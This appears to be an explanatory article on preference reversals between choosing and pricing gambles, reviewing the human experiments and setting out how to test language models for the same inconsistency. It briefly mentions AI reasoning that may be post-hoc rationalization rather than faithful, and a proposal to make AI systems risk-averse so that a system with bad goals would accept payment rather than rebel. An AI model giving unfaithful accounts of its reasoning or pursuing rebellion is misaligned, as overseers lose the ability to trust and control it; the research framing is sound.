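# Preference reversals in language models: do stated risk reasoning and prices match the choices they make?

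## What is compared: choices, prices and stated reasons

A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the gamble they turned down. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described the pattern in people in 1971. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that language models now rank alternatives and recommend actions. Researchers can therefore look for the same pattern in them. Models also write out reasons for their choices, so researchers can check whether the reasons match the choices.

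### Gambles and what they are worth

A gamble is a set of possible payoffs with a probability for each. One pair of gambles is enough to explain nearly everything that follows. The P-bet pays $5 with a probability of 80%, and otherwise nothing. The $-bet pays $20 with a probability of 20%, and otherwise nothing. (Researchers use these names for any pair of this shape, a likely small prize against an unlikely large one. Some write "D-bet" for the $-bet.)

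The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. This is 0.8 × $5 = $4 for the P-bet and 0.2 × $20 = $4 for the $-bet, so someone who played either gamble thousands of times would average about $4 a round. The result of a single round varies more with the $-bet. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the average, is $2 for the P-bet and $8 for the $-bet. Because the expected values are equal, they can't explain a firm preference for one bet over the other. The obvious explanation is an attitude to risk.

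*Expected utility theory* (Collins) describes three standard attitudes to risk. A risk-averse person prefers a gamble's expected value in cash to the gamble itself, and so takes a sure $4 over either bet. A risk-seeking person prefers the gamble. A risk-neutral person chooses by expected value alone, and so is indifferent between $4, the P-bet and the $-bet. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. It is below the expected value for a risk-averse person, above it for a risk-seeking person, and equal to it for a risk-neutral person.

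Calculating a certainty equivalent requires a utility function u, which gives the worth to a person of each amount of money. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility, which is the sum of the payoffs' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose utility is the square root of the winnings, so that four times the money has only twice the utility. The P-bet then has an expected utility of 0.8 × √5, about 1.79, and its certainty equivalent is 1.79 squared, or $3.20. The same calculation gives 80 cents for the $-bet.

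| Utility of x dollars | Attitude to risk | Certainty equivalent of the P-bet | Certainty equivalent of the $-bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | averse | $3.20 | $0.80 |
| x | neutral | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| x² | seeking | $4.47 | $8.94 |

The particular curves do not matter much. Anyone who maximizes expected utility and has diminishing returns to money will value this P-bet above this $-bet and choose it, while someone with increasing returns will value the $-bet more and choose that. No row of the table has a person choosing the P-bet while valuing the $-bet more, and adding rows with more sharply curved utility functions would not produce one. A preference reversal is therefore a conflict between two measurements of what should be one attitude, rather than an extreme case of risk aversion.

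None of the three risk attitudes in the table is in itself a mistake, even when it leads a model to turn down the option with the higher expected value. Expected utility theory allows all three, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four challenges to the claim that the theory covers every rational preference.

An elicitation procedure is a way of asking for a preference. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, distinguish choice tasks, in which a person picks one of two options, from valuation tasks, in which a person states the number that would make two options equally good. In one valuation task, a person states the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble. That price should be the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they consider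 as good as the gamble. In another, they see a list of sure amounts and say for each whether they would take the money or the gamble. Procedure invariance is the assumption that equivalent procedures like these all rank options the same way. A preference reversal, if it is real, violates that assumption.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. In a process called sampling, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. Lower temperatures favor the likelier tokens more strongly, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. If a model at temperature 1 would answer "P-bet" 70% of the time and "$-bet" 30%, then at temperature 0.5 it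 would answer "P-bet" about 84% of the time, and at temperatures close to zero, almost every time.

Model developers are discouraging or preventing the use of a low temperature to remove the randomness from a test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave the temperature setting out, and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommends the default of 1.0. In practice, testers ask the same question many times and measure how often each answer comes up.

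Those repeated questions usually go out as separate calls. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which programs reach Claude is stateless, meaning that the model receives only the text sent with each request (an optional beta feature can keep a conversation going). A tester can therefore ask for the choice and the two prices in three separate calls, none of which contains the answers to the others. People in a laboratory, by contrast, remember their earlier answers. A model also has access to its earlier answers if the questions share a conversation, but Gu, Wang and Han (2025) warn against this in *Alignment Revisited* because an earlier answer can make later ones more consistent with it.

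A drawback of this separation is that no single respondent chooses one gamble and prices the other higher. There is only a spread of choices and a spread of prices. The inconsistency rate is the probability that an independently drawn choice and pair of prices rank the two gambles differently. Suppose a model picks the P-bet in 80% of its choices and prices it higher in 80% of its pairs of prices. The two procedures favor the P-bet equally often, yet the inconsistency rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would have a rate of 50%. O'Donoghue and colleagues show more generally that when people's answers are noisy, a stable preference need not produce the same percentages in choices and in valuations. Their basic requirement for one person is only that both probabilities fall on the same side of one half.

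Most current models also work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text is called chain of thought, and it can change the answer because each token depends on the ones before it. Reasoning settings control how much of it a model writes. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five, with the caution that a level is "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Users cannot switch reasoning off in some of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. With these models, a tester may only be able to compare more reasoning with less, rather than reasoning with none.

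Testers may not see a model's full chain of thought. OpenAI does not return its models' reasoning tokens to the user. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that users of Claude get at most a summary written by a different model, and that recent Claude models return no thinking text unless the request asks for it. So "the model's reasoning" can mean the chain of thought, a summary of it, or an explanation inside the final answer. These can differ. For example, a model may write a calculation in its visible answer after it has already made its choice in the hidden chain of thought.

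### Three comparisons

People who doubt or trust a model's stated preferences often conflate three questions: whether its choice agrees with its prices, whether its choice agrees with the calculation in the same answer, and whether its stated general priorities predict its choices over many cases. The examples below are invented.

A preference reversal can be detected from choices and prices alone, without reading the model's reasoning. For example, a model might choose the P-bet over the $-bet, then in two further calls give lowest selling prices of $3.80 for the P-bet and $5.50 for the $-bet. If repeated calls keep giving this pattern, it is a preference reversal. The choice looks risk-averse, but the $5.50 price looks risk-seeking because the $-bet's expected value is only $4. The three answers are not enough to tell which of them to believe.

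A model's choice can also be compared with the calculation in the same answer. The pair of gambles with equal expected values can't test this by itself, because a model that computes $4 for both can pick either without contradicting its arithmetic. A test can instead offer the $-bet against a sure $3. If the model writes that 0.2 × $20 is $4, says it will go by expected value, and then takes the $3, it contradicts itself within a single answer. This contradiction depends on the stated rule as well as the multiplication. If the model had written that the gamble averages $4 but that it would still rather have $3 than an 80% chance of nothing, the choice would follow from the stated reason. Calculating an expected value does not commit a model to maximizing it, so a tester has to record the decision rule along with the calculation.

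Even perfect agreement between stated reasons and choices does not show that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. It may instead be post-hoc rationalization, which justifies an answer settled by something else, and a model that rationalizes fluently will give reasons that match its choices every time. Telling the two apart requires an intervention, such as editing the reasoning to see whether the choice changes.

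Checking whether a model acts on its general priorities requires many cases. Gu and colleagues treat a model's answer to a question of principle as its stated preference, and the principle that its decisions in concrete situations favor as its revealed preference. One of their measures of the gap is the difference between the probability that the model favors a principle when asked in general and the probability that it acts on that principle in context. Suppose a tester asks a model in ten different ways whether expected value should count for more than a likely win, and it says yes nine times. The tester then gives it 100 decisions modeled on the $5/$20 pair, some about prizes and others about business deals or research grants, with the large payoff raised slightly in each so that the long shot has the higher expected value. The model takes the long shot in 35, so the gap is 0.90 − 0.35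 = 0.55. The 65 safe picks are stronger evidence of a gap than one would be, because the model might have had a special reason for a single pick.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reserves the word "revealed" for choices that have consequences, where the model must go on to perform the task it picked. By that standard, a choice between imaginary gambles is still only a statement. Tests with hypothetical money need a looser sense of "revealed", which covers any preference inferred from choices rather than words. *Mind the Gap* (2026) objects that when a test forces a choice between two options, strong preference, indifference and uncertainty all produce the same answer. For example, a risk-neutral model has no preference between the bets in the $5/$20 pair, but it must name one. If it always names whichever comes first, and the test always lists the P-bet first, the model will appear risk-averse.

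A model can pass any one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model might choose the P-bet and set a selling price of $3.20 for it and 80 cents for the $-bet. Its choice and prices would be consistent, matching the square-root row of the table. Yet it could still state in every answer that it decides by expected value, and then give up the $-bet for a sure $3, which is less than the bet's expected value. A second model might write, when choosing, that the averages tie and so it will take the likelier win, and write, when pricing, that it would not sell a chance at $20 for less than $5.50. Each answer follows from the reasons given with it, but together they make a preference reversal. A third model might state that it generally favors safe options and pick them in 95 cases out of 100, but precede many of those picks with working that recommends the risky option. Its stated priority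 would predict its choices very well, but its working would be a poor predictor.

### Why it matters to someone who relies on a model

*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* opens with a small business that asks a model which sales lead to call first and, in a separate session, what each lead is worth. One lead is an 80% chance of a $500 job and the other is a 20% chance of a $2,000 job, which is the standard pair with the payoffs multiplied by a hundred. A model with a reversal ranks the $500 lead first but gives the $2,000 lead a higher price. Either answer is defensible alone, but an owner who asks only one of the questions won't see that the other would have given a different ranking.

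If the model trades for its user, the conflict can cost money directly. Suppose the model starts with the $-bet and will buy as well as sell at the prices above, $3.80 for the P-bet and $5.50 for the $-bet. A trader offers to swap the P-bet for the $-bet, and the model accepts because it chooses the P-bet over the $-bet. The trader then buys the P-bet from the model for $3.80 and sells back the $-bet for $5.50. The model again holds the $-bet but has lost $1.70, and the trader can repeat the cycle. *AI Revealed Preferences* describes this danger, known as Dutch-booking, as a security risk for AI systems that lack stable preferences. Such a sequence of trades would rarely be possible in real markets. But Gu and colleagues point out that people cannot check every intermediate decision of a model that works on its own, and a user in that position relies on the model's stated principles to predict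 what it will do.

The same difficulty faces anyone who wants to know what a model prefers. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The hope is that a system with bad goals would then accept a modest, reliable payment rather than gamble on rebellion. One of the first steps it recommends is to measure how risk-averse current systems are. A model that chooses the P-bet but asks $5.50 for the $-bet would be classified as risk-averse by its choice and risk-seeking by its price.

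## The human experiments on choosing and pricing gambles

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein predicted preference reversals in people before they became the first to report them. In 1968 they found that people's choices between gambles depended mostly on the probabilities, while the prices people set depended mostly on the amounts of money at stake. Some people should therefore choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher. They tested this prediction in three experiments, reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971).

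### The original experiments

In one pair of bets, the first had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values are nearly equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose one imaginary bet from each pair, worked on something else for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet.

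The students chose the P-bet about half the time, but 70% of them never priced it above the $-bet in the same pair. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the $-bet higher in every pair in which they had chosen the P-bet. Their selling prices averaged 7 cents below expected value for P-bets and $3.56 above it for $-bets.

Choosing the P-bet while pricing the $-bet higher is now called a standard reversal. The opposite, choosing the $-bet while pricing the P-bet higher, is called a nonstandard reversal and was rare. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, treats this imbalance as the defining feature of the effect, because someone answering at random would produce both kinds. The table gives each kind as a share of all the pairs participants judged.

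| Experiment | Participants | Prices | Standard reversals | Nonstandard reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1971 | 173 students | Selling, imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Second, 1971 | 66 students | Buying, imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Third, 1971 | 14 students | Selling, real | 32.1% | 4.8% |
| Las Vegas, favorable bets | 44 casino players | Selling, real | 38.2% | 5.2% |

In the second experiment, people stated the most they would pay to play a bet. These buying prices were much lower than the earlier selling prices, and they are a weaker test of expected utility theory. Someone who pays $3 for a bet and wins $16 ends up $13 ahead, so a buyer compares different outcomes from someone choosing between bets, and the theory permits some reversals. It permits none with selling prices, yet Lichtenstein and Slovic found more reversals with selling prices than with buying prices.

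The third experiment was designed to get careful answers. Each of the 14 participants made every choice and set every price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. They then played the bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8. Eleven still gave standard reversals. An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic concerns a student who chose a 35-in-36 chance of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. He priced the first bet at 400 points each time, the most he could win from it, and the second at 500, 650 and 550.

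The experimenter then pressed those 11 people to change their answers, if necessary by walking them through a cycle of trades in which they would keep losing points. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, and three more did so after they understood the cycle. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings. One participant explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing but at "relative point value" when bidding.

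Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) took their next study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game for volunteers who bought chips with their own money. When players chose the P-bet from a favorable pair, they later priced the $-bet higher 81% of the time, but when they chose the $-bet, they priced the P-bet higher only 10% of the time. Nobody picked chips worth more than 25 cents, though one player finished $83.50 ahead and another lost $82.75.

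The casino game also included unfavorable bets, made by swapping the amounts to win and lose, for which the predicted pattern is the opposite. If people give a large sum more weight when pricing than when choosing, they should pay more to escape the $-bet, with its large possible loss, than to escape the P-bet, even when they have just chosen the $-bet. Players did so in 76% of the cases in which they chose the $-bet. This counts against two other explanations of the original effect, that sellers ask too much out of habit or that gamblers hold on to bets for the fun of playing them. Either motive would have raised the price of an unfavorable $-bet, making this result less likely. The evidence from unfavorable bets is less clear, however, because the analysis left out 182 of the 530 pairs of answers, mostly cases where a player had given one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

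### Real incentives

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott did not believe that these findings applied to economic decisions. Most of the bets had been imaginary, and in the 1971 experiment with real payoffs, participants did not learn how points converted into dollars until the end. Their 1979 experiments were "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics", in words quoted by Braga.

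Grether and Plott used the same pairs of bets, with dollar payoffs. One group received a flat $7 whatever they answered, and another played or sold a bet for real. The experimenters paid out on only one task, drawn at random at the end, so that earlier winnings would not change anyone's attitude to risk. Prices conflicted with 56% of P-bet choices in the flat-fee group and 70% in the group with money at stake, so incentives if anything made the effect larger. In a second experiment, they addressed haggling by asking for the exact sum that would leave the person indifferent between the money and the bet, instead of a minimum selling price. About as many reversals appeared.

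Other economists had a little more success in reducing reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel multiplied the nominal payoffs by 100, in play money that entitled participants to a share of 2,000 Swiss francs. Standard reversals followed 45% of P-bet choices, compared with 67% for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's experiment. Robert Reilly put each participant's $4 stake on the desk at the start so that losses would feel real. He also tried telling people the expected value of every bet. This reduced reversals by a statistically significant amount, but they remained common, so difficulty calculating expected values can explain only some of the effect.

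### The selling procedure

Experimenters who use real selling prices must give people a reason to state their true price. The usual method comes from a 1964 paper by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The participant owns a bet and states the lowest price they would accept for it. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the participant sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the participant plays the bet.

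Someone whose certainty equivalent for the P-bet is $3.20 does best to state that price. If they state $4 and the offer is $3.60, they keep a bet worth $3.20 to them when they could have sold it for $3.60. If they state $2.50 and the offer is $2.80, they sell the bet for less than it is worth to them. They can't gain by bluffing because the stated price doesn't affect the offer.

During the 1980s, Charles Holt, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, and Uzi Segal found a gap in this reasoning. Participants state a price before seeing the offer, so they are really choosing a larger gamble, with some chance of each cash offer and some chance of playing the bet. The argument for stating an honest price depends on the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which holds that a preference between two things does not change when each becomes one branch of the same larger gamble. Karni and Safra showed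 that for people who violate the axiom, the best price to state can differ from the certainty equivalent. Holt made a similar point about paying participants for one randomly drawn task. Segal showed that problems can arise even when people satisfy independence, if they treat a two-stage gamble differently from a one-stage gamble with the same overall odds. On any of these accounts, the procedure could produce reversals in people whose preferences are perfectly transitive.

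The objection is theoretically sound, but reversals also occur in experiments where it cannot apply. The first 1971 experiment had no random offers and no payment that depended on the answers. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) describes another test, in which Cox and Epstein asked participants to value both bets in a pair, let them play the one they valued more, and bought the other for a flat fee. This removed most of the random draws, but the reversals remained. Cox and Grether reduced reversals by replacing the random-offer procedure with markets in which several people traded, but this changed much more than the random offer.

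### Intransitive preferences and the added sure amount

Another possibility is that people report their preferences accurately, but those preferences are intransitive, meaning they form a cycle. Someone might prefer the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to $4.50, and $4.50 to the P-bet. Their certainty equivalent is then above $4.50 for the $-bet and below it for the P-bet, so they would truthfully price the $-bet higher while choosing the P-bet. Regret theory, in which people anticipate how they would feel on learning what the rejected option would have paid, allows such preferences.

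A choice and two prices cannot separate an intransitive preference from a mistaken price. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated them by adding a sure amount of money. The method has four steps:

1. Ask for a choice between the P-bet and the $-bet, and for a price for each.
2. Keep the cases in which the person chose the P-bet, and in which a sure amount set in advance lies between the two prices, below that of the $-bet and above that of the P-bet.
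3. Look at the same person's choice between the $-bet and the sure amount, and at their choice between the P-bet and the sure amount.
4. Compare those two choices with the prices.

The invented prices from the previous section were $3.80 for the P-bet and $5.50 for the $-bet. With a sure $4.50 as a third option, these prices imply that the person should take the $-bet over the $4.50 and the $4.50 over the P-bet. If they do both, those two choices agree with the prices, but they form a circle with the person's earlier choice of the P-bet over the $-bet. If they take the $4.50 over the $-bet, they have priced the $-bet at more than they will give up for it.

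| $-bet or $4.50? | P-bet or $4.50? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet | $4.50 | Intransitive preference |
| $4.50 | $4.50 | $-bet overpriced |
| $-bet | P-bet | P-bet underpriced |
| $4.50 | P-bet | Both bets mispriced |

The choices in the last three rows are transitive, so those reversals come from an inconsistency between choices and prices, which violates procedure invariance. Of the reversals that Tversky and colleagues could diagnose, about two-thirds came from overpricing the $-bet alone and about a tenth from intransitivity. The remaining quarter involved underpricing the P-bet, mostly combined with overpricing the $-bet.

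In the sessions with real payoffs, the experimenters drew one pair of bets at the end. The participant then played either the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher, with an even chance of each. Prices served only to rank the bets, so the experiment also avoided the random offers of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which could have distorted the prices.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, point out a drawback of that solution. If only the order of the prices affects the payment, participants have no reason to get the amounts right, so calling a price too high or too low is risky. They also object to how the test uses the sure amount. A person's preferences may run in a circle only over some range of sums, perhaps from $4.20 to $4.60, and a test that offers $5 will miss it. The share attributed to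 intransitivity could therefore be too low, but it could also be too high, because people who answer a little inconsistently will sometimes complete a circle by accident.

### Why prices follow the prize

Overpriced $-bets may account for most reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people pricing a bet start from the amount to win and adjust it downward for everything else, usually by too little. The resulting error is small for a P-bet, which needs hardly any adjustment, but larger for a 20% chance of $20, which needs a very large one. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, because they can compare the two probabilities and the two prizes directly.

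An attribute counts for more when the answer is in the same units, a general principle that Tversky and colleagues call scale compatibility. Payoffs and prices are both in dollars, so payoffs weigh more heavily in pricing than in choosing. Scale compatibility is one case of what psychologists call contingent weighting, in which the weight a person gives to each attribute depends on the task. Another is prominence, the tendency for the more important attribute to weigh more heavily in a choice than in a matching task such as pricing.

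The second 1971 experiment provides some of the most direct evidence that people weigh a gamble's features differently when choosing and when pricing, because its 49 pairs varied the payoffs independently. The larger the $-bet's prize was relative to the P-bet's, the more people priced the $-bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio was unrelated to how many chose the P-bet (−0.03). The larger the $-bet's possible loss was relative to the P-bet's, the more people chose the P-bet (0.82), but this difference had no such effect on prices. If people used a single utility function for both tasks, the same features would affect both their choices and their prices.

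Scale compatibility also implies that changing the units of people's answers should change the pattern of reversals. Collins and James tested this with 60 people. In one condition, participants set selling prices for bets in dollars, as usual. In the other, they started with an amount of cash and stated what probability of winning a given prize would be just as good. Someone might equate $5 with a 70% chance of $12, and $6 with a 25% chance of $40. If offered both gambles, they should choose the second, because they matched it to more money. Standard reversals occurred in 45% of cases with dollar answers and 17% with probability answers.

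In an earlier experiment by David Butler and Graham Loomes, which Collins and James used as a comparison, the imbalance between standard and nonstandard reversals switched direction when people answered with probabilities instead of money prices. With prices, about 50% of responses were standard reversals and fewer than 1% were nonstandard. With probabilities, 5% were standard and 18% were nonstandard. Overpricing of large prizes alone would not produce the results for probability answers, but putting extra weight on probability when the task asks for a probability would.

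Collins and James also checked whether people made the mistake of valuing a gamble above another with the same prize and a better chance of winning. People made this mistake more often when they answered with probabilities than with dollar prices, even though their probability answers agreed better with their choices and so produced fewer reversals.

### How much noise can explain

People give different answers to the same question on different days, and some mismatches between choices and prices must come from that. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what it would look like if it were the whole story. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the P-bet, r the probability of an error in choosing, and s the probability of an error in pricing. A standard reversal occurs when someone who prefers the P-bet chooses correctly and prices wrongly, or when someone who prefers the $-bet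 does the opposite:

standard = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

nonstandard = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

The rate of standard reversals exceeds the rate of nonstandard reversals by (2p − 1)(s − r). Noise alone can therefore make standard reversals more common if most people truly prefer the P-bet (p > 0.5) and pricing is more error-prone than choosing (s > r). With p = 0.8, r = 0.05 and s = 0.3, standard reversals make up 23.5% of cases and nonstandard reversals 8.5%, even though nobody's preference has changed. This weakens the argument that an imbalance alone rules out random error.

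Errors alone still do not explain the 1971 data. As long as errors are less likely than correct answers, they can only push an observed percentage toward 50%. In the first experiment, students priced the P-bet higher in 11.6% of pairs, so the true percentage of pairs in which they preferred it would have to be 11.6% or less. But they chose the P-bet in 51% of pairs, so the same percentage would also have to be at least 51%. Errors could account for both results only if the choices were close to coin tosses, but the students rated the strength of their preferences at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The average was no lower for the choices that their prices later contradicted.

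More recent work lets the amount of noise vary with the gamble, and Loomes and Pogrebna show how such noise can imitate intransitive preferences. Suppose that people choose the P-bet and the $-bet equally often when offered both, and that they are evenly split between either bet and the same sure amount, but that their choices between the $-bet and cash are more variable. Offered a somewhat larger sum, they still take the $-bet 27% of the time but the P-bet only 7%. The chance of a circle in the standard direction is then 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.93, or about 12.6%, and in the other direction 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 2.6%. A researcher who tested 100 such people once each would expect 12 or 13 circles in the standard direction and two or three in the other, and would probably report systematic intransitivity where there was none.

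To get around this, Loomes and Pogrebna asked the same questions repeatedly. In their second experiment, 184 people chose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. They also chose four times between each bet and each of a series of sure amounts. From these choices, the researchers estimated the sum that each person would choose over the bet half the time, which gave a certainty equivalent without any pricing. The same people then valued each bet directly four times, through a form of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The researchers kept any mention of prices, buying or selling off the screen and always started the answer slider at zero.

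When the researchers inferred values from choices, only 13 people valued one bet more but usually chose the other, 12 of them in the standard direction. When they used the direct valuations, 118 people did so, 117 of them in the standard direction. The $-bet had an expected value of £12.50, but its average value was £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 when stated directly. The same people looked clearly risk-averse about the $-bet in their choices and clearly risk-seeking in their valuations. The average value of the P-bet differed much less between the two methods, at £8.18 from choices and £8.87 from direct valuations.

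Noise around a single preference cannot account for this. Eighty-five people chose the P-bet on all eight occasions but gave the $-bet a median value above £12, which is more than the P-bet could pay. The valuations were not careless, since people who gave a high value to one $-bet also gave a high value to another (a rank correlation of 0.92). But their direct valuation of a $-bet was only weakly related to the value their own choices implied (0.17), so valuing seems to be a separate and consistent process. Intransitivity is also an unlikely explanation, because almost everyone's choices were transitive once the researchers had collected enough of them.

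Random choice seems to explain the reversals that remain when people value gambles in probabilities instead of dollars. Collins and James fitted a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy in which a person has one utility function but chooses and values with some randomness. The model fit dollar prices badly, predicting about 21% standard reversals and 20% nonstandard when the actual rates were 45% and 3%. It came closer for probability answers, predicting 23% and 10% when the actual rates were 17% and 10%. Collins and James conclude that the units of the answer explain the excess of reversals in the classic experiment and that random choice explains the rest.

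### Hard comparisons, for risk and for delay

Shubatt and Yang (2024, updated October 2026), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, instead trace the overpricing to the difficulty of comparing options. Some pairs are harder to compare than others, even when the difference in value is the same. For example, it is easy to see that a 25% chance of $27 (otherwise $3) is better than a 20% chance of $20 (otherwise $3.20). It is less obvious that a sure $9 is better than the $20 gamble, although the sure $9 and the $27 gamble have the same expected value. Comparing the $20 gamble with cash means weighing a higher top prize against a lower chance of winning it.

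In their model, a person receives a noisy signal about which of two options is better. The signal is more precise when the difference in value is large relative to how dissimilar the options are, and most precise when one option is better in every respect. In a direct choice, the noise makes people inconsistent but doesn't bias them toward either option. It does create a bias when they value an option against a list of prices. If they can hardly tell how the option compares with any price on the list, their answer drifts toward the middle of the list.

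In the $5/$20 pair, the P-bet (an 80% chance of $5) is fairly similar to cash, so people can place it on a list of sums with reasonable accuracy. The $-bet (a 20% chance of $20) is hard to compare with any sure sum. On a list that runs from nothing to $20, a person who would be content with $3 for the $-bet might answer $6, because the middle of the list, $10, pulls the answer upward. That person would then price the $-bet above the P-bet but still choose the P-bet.

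The argument also applies beyond risk, for example to delayed payments, which involve a trade-off between amount and delay. A person might choose $60 in two months over $100 in three years, yet say the $100 is worth more in cash today. Tversky and colleagues had already reported reversals of this kind. Shubatt and Yang reproduced the standard reversals with gambles and found the equivalent pattern with delayed payments. When participants instead valued gambles by stating a probability, and delayed payments by stating a length of time, the aggregate reversals disappeared in both settings. The result for delay is more impressive because the model had predicted it before anyone ran the experiment.

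Scale compatibility would also predict fewer reversals after a change of units, so this finding does not favor either theory. Evidence about choices favors the newer one. Shubatt and Yang's measure of difficulty predicts which questions people will answer inconsistently when they see them again. Inconsistent answers were 15 percentage points more common for the hardest trade-offs than for the easiest. Scale compatibility concerns the weights that people give to payoffs and probabilities, and does not predict which choices will be unstable.

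### Where experts still differ

For the classic pairs of gambles, preference reversal is real, and its main cause is the prices people give the $-bet. Weak incentives and faults in the selling procedure do not explain it. Few researchers would now dispute this, but a recent reanalysis questions how far the finding extends to other gambles.

O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 323 earlier experiments that compared choices with valuations, and another 424 from two recent papers. In roughly 70% to 80% of them, people favored the safer option more often in choices than in valuations. But most of these comparisons use percentages for a whole group, which can differ between tasks even when each person's preferences are stable. Suppose 60% of people prefer the P-bet and favor it 90% of the time in choices but only 55% of the time in prices, because pricing is harder. The other 40% prefer the $-bet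 and favor the P-bet 10% of the time in both tasks. The group then chooses the P-bet 58% of the time but prices it higher only 37% of the time, although each person leans the same way in both tasks. After allowing for noise and differences between people, O'Donoghue and colleagues could not reject stable preferences in 80% to 90% of the experiments.

That is partly because group percentages are a weak test. Even under the strictest assumptions O'Donoghue and colleagues considered, half of all possible combinations of percentages are compatible with stable preferences. The 424 recent experiments also recorded both choices and valuations from each person, which allowed a sharper analysis. Assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groupings. Surprisingly, choices were more risk-averse than valuations in about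 half of the groupings and less risk-averse in the rest. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome gamble, while valuations tended to be more cautious when the gamble had three outcomes.

The original researchers designed those experiments for other purposes, and a rejection might reflect the assumed distributions rather than unstable preferences. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that people are always more cautious when they choose than when they price. They give no good reason to doubt the classic effect, because 85 people in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment always chose the P-bet yet valued the $-bet above the most the P-bet could pay. Each of them showed the conflict individually, so it cannot be an artifact of pooling different people's answers.

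Experts also disagree about how people price the P-bet. Tversky and colleagues found that people sometimes underprice it, and a drift toward the middle of the price list would have that effect on a bet with a high chance of winning. Loomes and Pogrebna found slight overpricing, which fits better with the idea that people start from the prize and adjust downward too little. The results may differ because the studies collected prices in different ways, but no one has settled this. Intransitivity is also contested. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) observed that researchers had not yet agreed on any situation that reliably produces it, because random error can create the same patterns. Loomes and Pogrebna's results from repeated choices have since strengthened the case that it plays at most a small part in choices between gambles.

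Researchers disagree about whether each person has a correct price for a gamble. Shubatt and Yang assume that each person has one stable set of preferences, and that hard comparisons distort how people express them. Many psychologists hold that people construct a preference when someone asks for it, in which case there may be no correct price. Loomes and Pogrebna take no side, and use "overvalued" only to mean valued above what a person's choices imply. Someone who trusted prices more than choices could say of the same data that people undervalue the $-bet when they choose.

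## Testing a language model for choice-price reversals

A tester can collect the same kinds of choices and prices from a language model as the human experiments did, but in much larger numbers. Loomes and Pogrebna wanted people to make each choice without remembering earlier ones. They estimated that a thorough study of one pair could take four or five hundred choices per person, but feared that so many would discourage people and spoil the data, so they settled for four repetitions of most questions. Separate calls to a model carry no memory of earlier answers, and a tester can easily make five hundred of them.

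In May 2026, a contributor to the forum LessWrong posted the results of such a test, the source of the sales-lead example in the first section. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each answered three questions (the choice and two selling prices) about each of 36 pairs of gambles, in three formats and at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Each question was repeated ten times in every format and setting, for a total of 25,920 calls.

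### A procedure for the test

1. Build pairs that set a likely small prize against an unlikely large one. Make the expected values equal in some pairs, slightly higher for the P-bet in others, and slightly higher for the $-bet in the rest.
2. Add dominance checks, which are pairs where one gamble is plainly better, such as an 80% chance of $5 against a 70% chance of $4.
3. Ask for the choice and the two selling prices in separate calls, and repeat each call many times.
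4. List the P-bet first in half of the choice calls and second in the other half, and keep the two sets of results apart.
5. Run the whole test again in at least one other wording.
6. Fix a tie rule: how close two prices must be to count as equal, and how to score them if they are.
7. Preregister the test, which means publishing the pairs, prompts, number of calls, tie rule and planned analysis before collecting any answers.
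8. Report results for each pair as well as averages.

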